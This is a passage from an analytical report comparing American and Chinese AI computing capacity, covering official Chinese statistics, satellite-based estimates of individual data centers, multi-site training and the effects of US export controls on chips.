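Since the report specifies 16 bits, 1.6 million is the better reading. It falls between ChinaTalk's two counts of chips inside China, 1.36 million without smuggled chips and 1.82 million with them. Installation delays could also account for the gap. If a fifth of a 2.0 million stock was not yet running, 1.6 million would be left. The official figure therefore supports a home stock of 1.5 to 2 million H100e better than the demand-side estimate does. Assuming the official figure covers only facilities in China, it does not include chips rented abroad.

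The precision of an official figure needs checking every time. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) ("Digital China development report") gave a national total of 280 EFLOPS at 32 bits. That total covered computing of every kind, so comparing it with the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing at 16 bits a year later would not show growth. Even the 16-bit total may be too high if some operators submitted 8-bit or sparse ratings, either of which is usually twice the dense 16-bit rating.

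The official series has grown unevenly. The first figure in the table follows from a statement by China's planning agency, reported in Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026), that capacity in March 2026 was 2.5 times that of a year earlier. The June 2025 figure comes from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) ("2025 China Computing Power Conference"). The conversions all assume 16-bit precision.

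| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 750 | 0.76 million |
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

Capacity barely grew in the second quarter of 2025 and then doubled in six months. The increase of about 810,000 H100e is hard to reconcile with chip supply. Epoch AI estimates the supply for all of 2025 at 530,000 H100e from Huawei and 480,000 from smuggling, so most of a year's new chips would have had to start running within those six months. Some of the jump probably came from counting facilities that already existed. The increase of 600,000 in the first half of 2026 is easier to believe, since Huawei's shipments alone could account for more than half of it.

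Gu reports that IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI computing at 725 EFLOPS in 2024, close to the official level in early 2025, and forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025. The official total jumped to 53% above that forecast.

### Coverage and reporting incentives

The government reports more capacity than it can monitor. In late December 2025 its national platform could monitor 857,000 PFLOPS, according to Gao (2025), *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* ("China has built over 100,000 high-quality datasets"). That was 54% of the year-end total. By the end of March 2026 the platform covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, or about 72%, according to CGTN (2026). Monitored capacity rose by about 510,000 PFLOPS in three months while the total rose by only about 290,000, so at least 40% of the newly monitored capacity must already have been in the year-end total. Figures for unmonitored facilities presumably come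 from operators and local governments.

Local governments have reasons to report high numbers. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) publicizes the province's second place in a national index of computing power. A province that competes in such rankings gains from counting every center, including half-empty ones. National targets may add to the pressure. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports the current target of 9,800 EFLOPS by the end of 2030, which was published in September 2026 and so can't have affected the 2025 total. Meeting it requires growth of only about 40% a year, far below the 177% recorded in the year to June, so officials have little need to inflate the figures to reach it.

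Owners of smuggled chips have the opposite incentive. Declaring a cluster of B200s to a provincial office could expose a company's supplier, so the company could leave the cluster out or report its capacity without naming the chips. The official total doesn't break capacity down by chip model, so outsiders can't tell how much smuggled hardware it includes.

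## The largest single cluster and the national total

The 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e in China at the end of 2025 were spread across many sites, and training one large model is easiest on chips in one place. This is a reason to compare the two countries' largest data centers as well as their national totals. At the end of 2025, the largest US data center led China's largest by about 4 to 1, a smaller lead than the roughly 7 to 1 in national stock. By November 2026, the lead between the largest data centers was about 12 to 1.

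### From cooling equipment to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the capacity of each unit:

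**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

IT power is what the computers can draw. The division is necessary because lights and power supplies also give off heat. The whole facility needs about 20 to 40% more than the IT power at its peak. The second step turns megawatts into chips:

**Chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)**

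For servers without a detailed data sheet, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for overhead, so an 800-watt chip counts as about 1,400 watts of IT power.

Documents can confirm or replace the cooling estimate. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the generators' number and size. Company filings sometimes give chip counts. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

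Colossus 2 is unusually well documented because SpaceX described it in the filing for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses that filing to count two batches of 110,000 Blackwell chips and one of at least 220,000. These 440,000 chips amount to about 1.11 million H100e. Their servers draw about 830 megawatts, or 946 after adding the usual 14% for other IT equipment. The visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the gas turbines about 900, so the estimates from chips, cooling and turbines agree within about 10%.

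By late November, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 megawatts. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's generating capacity at about 1,300 megawatts, enough for only about 930 to 1,080 megawatts of IT power after cooling. Epoch AI's higher power figure is therefore plausible only if SpaceX has added generators since Cleanview's count, and Cleanview reports that more are under construction.

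### Huawei's Horinger data center

Huawei hasn't published a chip count for its campus in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, so an estimate has to rely much more on the photographs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three groups of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern group because its roofs have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. That left four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts.

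Finished buildings can be empty, but satellite images can show signs that they are running. One image shows what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves between the satellite's recordings of each color. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such signs to date the start of operations to June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August for the third. The fourth should open in December.

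Epoch AI then multiplies the cooling-based capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger district, which gives 170 megawatts for the three running buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred the chips in each building from what Huawei was selling four months before it opened. They estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

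The widely quoted 7% comes from dividing 81,000 by 1.11 million. Dividing by the newer figure for Colossus 2 gives 5.5%. Even the top of the Horinger interval is less than a tenth of the newer figure, so errors in the Horinger estimate are unlikely to change the conclusion that Colossus 2 is many times larger.

Horinger probably isn't China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at a campus elsewhere in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may own and use. That estimate looks high. It assumes that all the chips are 910Cs, so the campus would need about 160,000 of them, a quarter of all the 910Cs Huawei had shipped by the end of 2025. Horinger accounts for 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026.

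### How wrong a site estimate can be

Satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building, and one chip model can provide six times as much compute per megawatt as another. The table takes the compute per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates at each of three real sites and applies it to a 170-megawatt site.

| Chips in the building | H100e per megawatt | H100e at 170 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
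| Nvidia H20 (Alibaba Zhangbei) | 190 | 32,000 |
| Mostly Ascend 910C (Horinger) | 480 | 81,000 |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Colossus 2) | 1,180 | 200,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates for a single site can change greatly with its assumptions about which chips are there. In June 2026, it listed Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, at 130,000 H100e. A month later, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* gave 32,000, assuming the chips are H20s. In November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, though its power hardly changed, because the new version replaced most of the 910Cs with weaker models. Cottier and Bye still name Wuhu as a site likely to match Horinger, but that is inconsistent with the lower estimate.

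Smuggled chips would cause the opposite error. If an owner filled a Chinese building with smuggled Blackwells, an estimate that assumed Ascends would be too low by a factor of about two and a half.

Errors in the power estimate are usually smaller. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. At a Google site in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts, and a permit implied almost the same figure. But when researchers mistook air-cooled condensers in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a building that could not have used that much. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment to base an estimate on.

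The occupancy figure for Horinger is another weak point, because it covers the whole district, not just Huawei's buildings. If those buildings are full, the site has about 107,000 H100e.

The search for sites could also have missed a larger one. Official statistics offer a partial check. Trivium China (2026) reported that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI computing in May 2026, 17% of the national total. At 16-bit precision, that is about 280,000 H100e. The Horinger and VNET sites together made up about 164,000 of this at the time. The remaining 116,000 or so could include perhaps one more site of similar size, but not one as large as Colossus 2. This check covers only Inner Mongolia, but China has concentrated many of its largest projects there.

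Adding up megawatts for a whole country would be much less informative. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States and 24 in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. These figures cover data centers of every kind, and China's AI chips do less computation per watt.

### The largest training run a site can support

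The size of a cluster limits how much computing can go into one model in a reasonable time:

**Training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds**

Utilization here is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. An H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilization, Horinger could deliver

81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

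The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4.

| Site | H100e | Operations in 90 days | Days for a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 180 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 120 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 10 |

A developer can make up for a small cluster by training longer, but only to a point. Horinger would take about four and a half years to match 90 days of training at Colossus 2, and by then both the chips and the training methods would be out of date.

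Using 16-bit rates and equal utilization favors Huawei. Its researchers first reported 30% utilization on Ascend chips, though Huawei later claimed 41%. At 30%, Horinger would deliver 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also believes that most leading developers now train at 8 bits. Blackwells run twice as fast at 8 bits and the 910C can't train that way, so on paper the gap between the sites grows from 18-fold to 36-fold.

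However, SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The published total for a site is therefore an upper bound on what one tenant can use. If each company had a third of Colossus 2, the largest 90-day run there would be 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, six times Horinger's.

Chinese developers have also trained good models with far less compute than their largest sites could provide. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and Horinger could do more than 60 such runs in 90 days. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If they were 910Cs, the cluster amounted to 38,000 H100e, less than half of Horinger. Money, or the number of chips any one company could get, may have limited these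 models, but the size of China's largest data center did not.

### Why analysts might prefer the largest cluster

If the concern is that a country could suddenly train a much more powerful model than anyone else, its largest cluster is the natural measure to watch. That cluster limits the size of the country's largest training run, at least while training stays at one site. It is also easier to observe than the national stock. Estimating the stock requires guessing how many chips were smuggled without being detected, whereas a site that draws hundreds of megawatts takes a year or two to build and is visible as soon as land clearing begins.

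Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens with Ascend 950 chips, and the VNET site to reach 388,000 in late 2027. DeepSeek is planning a data center of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab, parts of which could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. At Horinger's ratio of H100e to IT power, a full gigawatt of IT power would hold about 480,000 H100e. Epoch AI projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million H100e by the start of 2028. Opening dates often slip, but China would need several unexpected developments at once to catch up.

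The measure is also erratic. Epoch AI finds that the compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and five companies have held the record. In December 2025 the largest site was Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 470,000 H100e, just under four times the VNET site. Eleven months later the American lead had tripled, mostly because SpaceX had expanded one data center. The ratio of the national stocks changed far less over the same period, so a strategist who looked only at the largest site would have mistaken what was mainly construction timing for a dramatic shift in the balance of power.

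### Why the national total covers more of what AI compute does

AI developers use most of their compute outside their biggest training run, for experiments and for serving completed models to millions of people. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The largest site then listed for its use, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, had about 370,000, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Nearly four fifths of OpenAI's compute must therefore have been elsewhere.

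Reinforcement learning has made scattered chips more useful. It uses inference to generate the model's attempts at practice tasks, and the chips that do this need to communicate with the rest of the system much less often than chips in pretraining do.

Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller models, scientific work and other workloads. If AI matters to a country mainly because factories, offices and armed forces use it, the number of chips that can serve them is more important than the size of the country's largest cluster.

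A government might also order the owners of separate clusters to combine them for one run. Whether this would work is partly a technical question, and the evidence on it has improved a good deal since 2025.

### Training one model at several sites

In the usual method, called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, they exchange their proposed changes to the parameters and average them. For a model with 700 billion parameters, the changes take up 1.4 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

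Links get much slower with distance. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reports speeds of more than 500 gigabytes per second within a server, over 200 gigabits per second within a cluster, and sometimes only hundreds of megabits per second between distant data centers. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the connection between sites has to carry about 560 gigabits per second to keep up.

Large American companies can buy that much capacity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to the unused fiber-optic cable in the ground across the United States, and reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, at distances neither company has published. Data Center Frontier reports that Microsoft built its Atlanta campus to work as one system with sites hundreds of miles away. Electricity gives companies a strong reason to spread training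 across sites. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if past trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses.

The alternative is to communicate less. If each site trains its own copy for 24 steps before exchanging changes, and sends them at 4 bits instead of 16, traffic falls by a factor of 96, from 560 gigabits per second to about 6. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) tested a method of this kind with eight copies of a model. Training was about as fast with the copies in different places as with all eight in one data center, while ordinary data parallelism was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because they used only the minimum bandwidth available, and a company planning a large run would reserve more. Copies that drift apart between exchanges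 may also learn less from each operation.

In small tests, spreading reinforcement learning across distant sites has reduced throughput only modestly. *AuroraRL* (2026) sends only the parameters that have changed. With the trainer in the United States, throughput was 13.7% lower when the four chips generating attempts were spread across Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland than when all four were in Canada. The result is encouraging, but the test used only six GPUs and a model of 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about a run on 100,000 chips.

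China makes a bolder claim for its Future Network Test Facility, which it activated in December 2025. The facility connects 40 cities over about 34,000 miles of fiber and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by an infrastructure company. That figure could be true of a small model, or of sites that rarely exchange data, and still be far too high for a leading training run. Unless we know the size of the model, the number of chips at each site and the time between exchanges, the figure isn't good evidence that China can pool its national stock.

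Pooling a few neighboring sites is much more plausible. Besides Horinger and the VNET campus, Epoch AI lists a third running site in Inner Mongolia, Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, with 48,000 H100e. The three sites together have about 252,000 H100e. With a 10% loss from splitting the work across sites, they could deliver 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, more than it took to train Grok 4. However, the sites seem to have different owners, whose customers would lose service, and a slow or unreliable site can hold up the others.

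But Americans can pool their sites too. The five largest in the United States together have 4.85 million H100e, 19 times as much as the three in Inner Mongolia, so linking big sites does not narrow the gap. China's position would improve only if it could also use its many smaller clusters, which hold most of its chips. Even then, the ratio would only approach that of the national totals, and those clusters contain a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips that need different software. Single-site capacity is becoming a less strict limit on training, but China's national total still far exceeds the compute it could put into one model.

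### What each developer has

Since companies train models, a third option is to compare the compute that the leading developers can use, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
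| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to 6.1 million H100e, more than twice the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese companies and all uses, including compute rented abroad. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between AI laboratories and other businesses.

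There are no comparable estimates for Chinese developers. The figure most often quoted is DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 Nvidia chips, which 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* breaks down into 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Together these equal about 24,500 H100e. The figure dates from around the start of 2025, when OpenAI had about 386,000 H100e, or 16 times as much.

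DeepSeek is a small company, though, and ByteDance surely has much more. Everlyn and colleagues find that the largest Chinese hyperscaler leases a fifth of the country's data center capacity. If it also had a fifth of the 2.8 million H100e, it would have about 560,000, a third of OpenAI's total. This is a very rough guess. A company like ByteDance also needs many of its chips to recommend videos, so its model developers probably have less.

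This measure is the closest to what decides who builds the best models, because it includes compute for experiments and inference as well as the final training run. It is also the easiest to change, because a developer can double its compute by signing a contract, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1, and lose the added compute when the contract ends.

### How the ratio changes with the measure

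| Measure | Date | United States | China | Ratio | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | End of 2025 | 470,000 | 123,000 | 4 to 1 | How large a run can one site support? |
| Largest site | November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 | 12 to 1 | The same |
| Largest developer | End of 2025 | 1.74 million | perhaps 560,000 | 3 to 1 or more | How much can one company put into building and running its models? |
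| National total by location | End of 2025 | 13.6 million | 1.8–2.0 million | about 7 to 1 | How much AI work can the hardware in the country do? |

The 12 to 1 ratio depends on an old satellite image of the VNET site. The image, the latest that Epoch AI lists, is from May 2026, and one more building may open there by the end of the year.

The comparison also depends on whether sites outside China are counted. Epoch AI estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia has 584,000 H100e, nearly five times as much as the largest site found in China. Nobody has established who uses the Malaysian site. If one Chinese company rented all of it, the largest cluster available to a Chinese developer would be about 40% the size of Colossus 2, for as long as US rules allowed the lease to continue.

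## How export controls show up in the estimates

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, but the ratio doesn't show how much of the gap is due to export controls. American companies also spend far more on chips and would have bought more anyway. The controls have left several traces in the data on Chinese compute, though nearly all have other possible causes too.

### Weaker chips for China

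Export controls show up most clearly in the sales of chips that Nvidia designed to stay within each set of limits. Chinese companies legally bought A800s and H800s worth about 155,000 H100e in the year those chips were allowed, or 13,000 a month. They then bought H20s worth about 15,000 H100e a month. Monthly legal purchases of compute therefore grew by less than a fifth, although China bought six times as many chips and the world's annual sales of AI compute roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024.

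According to Epoch AI, China paid almost $18 billion for its H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e. An H800 had cost about $30,000. At 2024 prices, the same money would have bought about 630,000 H100s instead of the 224,000 H100e that China got. The H20 was still a good deal for generating text, because China's H20s have nearly three times the memory bandwidth of 630,000 H100s.

Export controls are the only plausible reason these chips exist, but the quantities purchased are harder to interpret because buyers who expected a ban may have ordered early. That would raise purchases before each new rule and lower them afterward.

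The October 2023 export controls may show up in the estimates as a drop in Nvidia's sales to China. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*, data center sales to China declined significantly in the quarter ending in January 2024 because of US licensing requirements. Fortune (2024) reports that China made up a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data center revenue that quarter. At 5%, that is about $0.9 billion out of $18.4 billion. Part of the drop was temporary, because the H20, Nvidia's export-compliant chip for China, did not go on sale until February.

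### The end of H20 sales

Nvidia's legal sales of H20s to China stopped after April 2025, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's rise to the pause in official exports that followed the US restriction. But the United States lifted that restriction in July, and Beijing then kept the H20 out.

A rough calculation divides the loss between the two governments. In its last full quarter of H20 sales to China, Nvidia sold 404,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100e. At that pace, China lost about 60,000 H100e to the US restriction between April and July, and another 110,000 over the rest of the year. Nearly two thirds of the loss therefore came after the United States changed its policy, though Beijing's share may be somewhat smaller because Nvidia would have needed time to restart sales.

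McGuire argued in December 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. That now looks less likely, because the United States approved a better chip, the H200, and Beijing restricted that as well.

### More smuggling during the ban

Smuggling seems to have increased while the H20 was unavailable. The Financial Times traced 24,000 smuggled chips to those months, with a combined compute of about 44,000 H100e. They would replace nearly 75% of the compute in a normal quarter of H20 sales, but only about 10% of the memory bandwidth, because there were so few chips. Smuggling therefore did little to replace the H20s that companies had used to serve users.

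Reports of smuggling may also have increased during the ban because the much faster Blackwell chips were becoming widely available, or because the press looked harder for smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate for those months can't show that the ban increased smuggling, because the model assumes that sellers could be larger then. Epoch AI reports that demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban, which is better evidence of a link. It is unclear whether demand rebounded once Beijing blocked the H20.

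### Scarce memory and rented clusters

The US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) show up in Huawei's choice of products, such as the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. A stockpile of foreign memory delayed the controls' effect on output, so they look weaker in an estimate for 2025 than they probably will in one for 2027.

Some of the shortage would exist without controls. HBM is scarce worldwide, and Epoch AI reports that even Nvidia, the largest buyer, is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply. Without controls, Huawei could probably have bought a good deal more memory than it can now, but it would have had to outbid Nvidia and Google for Samsung's.

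Rented clusters in Southeast Asia are the most ambiguous sign of export controls in the estimates. The controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to rent Nvidia's best chips, because they could rent them but not buy them. BIS treated such rentals as a possible way around the controls when it restricted them in November 2026. However, companies everywhere rent AI chips, and ByteDance would want some near TikTok's users even without the controls. The controls better explain why Chinese companies rent chips abroad instead of owning them than why they use compute abroad at all.

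### What China might have had without controls

Measuring the effect of the controls means comparing China's compute with an amount that nobody can observe:

**Effect of controls = compute China would have had without them − compute it has**

One way to estimate how much compute China lost to export controls is to assume it would have kept the share of Nvidia's sales it had while the A800 and H800 were legal to export to China. Epoch AI assigns about 20% of Nvidia's sales in that period to the two chips. Multiplying the number of chips by typical prices gives $4.7 billion, or about 18% of Nvidia's data center compute revenue, so 19% is a reasonable middle figure.

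McGuire's analysis gives Nvidia's output. Jensen Huang said Nvidia would make 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, double its 2024 production, and separate reporting put 80% of them in the Blackwell generation. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100e and each Hopper as one:

- 2024: 2.25 million × 1 ≈ 2.3 million H100e
- 2025: 4.5 million × (0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 9.9 million H100e
- China's 19% of both years ≈ 2.3 million H100e

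About a million of the 2024 chips may have been H20s, but without controls Nvidia could have sold them as full-speed chips.

The table compares the 2.3 million with what China obtained in 2024 and 2025. The lower figures for actual compute use ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling and the higher ones use Epoch AI's. Nearly all the Chinese-made chips date from these two years.

| What is counted | Without controls (H100e) | Actual (H100e) | Change |
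|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in China | 2.3 million | 0.7–0.9 million | 62–71% less |
| With Chinese-made chips | 2.3–3.2 million | 1.6–1.8 million | 23–51% less |
| With compute rented abroad | 2.3–4.2 million | 2.6–2.8 million | 39% less to 22% more |

The ranges without controls are wide because nobody knows how many Ascends China would have bought, or how many chips it would have rented, if it could have bought freely from Nvidia. The low end assumes none of either, which is implausible because Huawei had been building its chip business since before the 2022 controls and some companies would have rented anyway. The high end assumes as many of both as in reality, but companies with plenty of Nvidia chips at home would have had less need for them. The controls therefore probably reduced the compute available to Chinese companies, though by much less than they reduced the number of Nvidia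 chips in China.

### Why the calculation could be wrong

The 19% share may be too high for 2024 and 2025, because American companies increased their spending so quickly. McGuire finds that US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as their Chinese competitors, which would give China one eighth, or 12.5%, of the two countries' combined spending. Applying that share to Nvidia's output gives 1.5 million H100e, still roughly twice the Nvidia compute that reached China. But 12.5% is too low if McGuire is right that Chinese companies spend so little mainly because they can't get chips.

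A more cautious approach assumes that Chinese companies would have spent no more without the controls than they did with them. The money they spent on H20s would have bought 630,000 H100s, and they could have bought the smuggled chips openly, for a total of 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e. On this assumption, the controls cut the Nvidia compute entering China by 31 to 38%. This is close to a minimum, since buyers would probably have spent more if better chips had been on sale.

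The calculation could also understate the effect. The 19% comes from a year when the controls had already begun, and McGuire puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls at 20 to 25%. The calculation also assumes that Huawei could not have produced more than it did, but without any controls, Huawei could have used TSMC's factories and Korean memory.

Controls can also affect the American total. Chip supply is nearly fixed in the short run. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the United States therefore loses more compute than China gains from every H200 exported, because the same manufacturing capacity could make newer, faster chips. The argument applies less well to the H20. Nvidia had already used capacity to make 1.5 million of these deliberately slowed chips, and selling them at full speed would have taken little away from anyone else.

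If, without controls, China had received its 2.3 million H100e from Nvidia and Huawei had made as many chips as it did, China would have had about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025. The United States would have had between 12.5 million and its actual 13.6 million, where the low end assumes that American buyers would have given up 70% of China's extra chips. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would then have been a little under 4 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

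### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

In 2026 the United States loosened one of its main restrictions, which should have made the effect of controls easier to see. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s during the year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to make up about 60% of that compute and put the chance that almost none would arrive at 10%. The table converts his forecast at 2.5 H100e per B300.

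| Source | Forecast share | Forecast (H100e) | Estimate from later data (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 60% | 480,000 | 75,000–110,000 |
| Chinese-made Ascends | 25% | 200,000 | 880,000, including Ascends with foreign parts |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 15% | 120,000 | 300,000–590,000 smuggled |
| Total | | 800,000 | 1.3–1.6 million |

The figure for Ascend chips is Epoch AI's projection for the full year. The smuggling range is based on the $11 billion of suspect shipments that Nanos and colleagues found. Its lower end applies if the declared values include a large resale markup.

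H200s made up only about 6 to 8% of the total, so the outcome was close to the one Grunewald considered unlikely. A single miss doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate. China probably acquired more total compute than he forecast, despite getting about a fifth of the H200s, because Huawei and the smugglers supplied much more than he expected.

The shortage of H200s is weak evidence about US controls. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that BIS had approved about 880,000 chips by May and that the group of licensed buyers was still growing in July. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July report by The Information that Beijing's approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. That would be less than a quarter of the number BIS had approved.

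Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. Nvidia also had reason to sell fewer H200s. IFP reports that the company moved some H200 production capacity to its new Rubin chips to meet American demand.

Prices confirm that Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $115,000 per chip. The price reflects restrictions by both governments, since US controls alone can't explain why it tripled in a year when the United States was allowing more sales.

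Legal imports may still rise through weaker products. AsiaOne also relays a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US rules, for over $35 billion. If these cards fall below the threshold for data center chips, each provides at most 0.30 H100e, so 3 million would provide at most 900,000 H100e. The cards are only on order, so they don't yet belong in a count of China's stock.

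### The case that controls limit Chinese compute

McGuire and Grunewald both think the controls seriously limit Chinese compute. Their best evidence is that Huawei can't replace what Nvidia would have sold. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than a third of the compute in those H200s, which supports McGuire, although the estimate is higher than his own median case.

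Reports from Chinese companies also suggest that export controls are limiting China's compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes compute shortages as holding back Chinese AI and cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. That roughly fits the end-2025 estimates for OpenAI and for the chips inside China. But American cloud companies also say they are short of compute, so a shortage alone doesn't prove that controls are working. The small total number of chips divided among Chinese companies is better evidence.

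Huang disputes that China's compute is too small to matter. On a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI is a parallel computing problem, so China could simply use four or ten times as many chips, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The production estimates are strong evidence against this, because Huawei would need several times as much memory to make several times as many of its best chips, and it can't get it. Huang also said that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips, but most of those are not AI chips. His case is stronger on whether China can train a leading model at all, since its larger clusters could do that.

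### The case that controls help Huawei

Nvidia argues that the controls give the Chinese market to Huawei, and market shares seem to support this. Nvidia's share of AI chips sold in China had fallen below 60% before any H200s arrived, according to Tom's Hardware, and IDC put it at 34% in the first half of 2026. *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* (Tom's Hardware) reports a Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share could drop to 8% in the coming years, with domestic suppliers meeting around 80% of demand.

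Hall's *Why Nvidia's China AI share plunged from 95 to zero* gives a more extreme figure, but only for high-end chips. Hall blames Chinese enforcement as well as US controls. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) argues that the H200 came too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

A larger share doesn't mean the controls have increased Huawei's output. Huawei admits that it can't meet demand, and memory limits how many of its best chips it can make. As long as that is true, banning Nvidia doesn't let Huawei make more of those chips this year, and Huawei wouldn't necessarily lose many sales if Nvidia were allowed back. The controls could still help Huawei by raising prices, which would give it more money for new factories.

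Export controls could also improve Huawei's software. Epoch AI describes a possible cycle in which Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's Ascend chips, expose the chips' faults and help Huawei fix them. The better software would then attract more users. Epoch AI considers this cycle still at an early stage, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

### The case that smuggling and renting undo the controls

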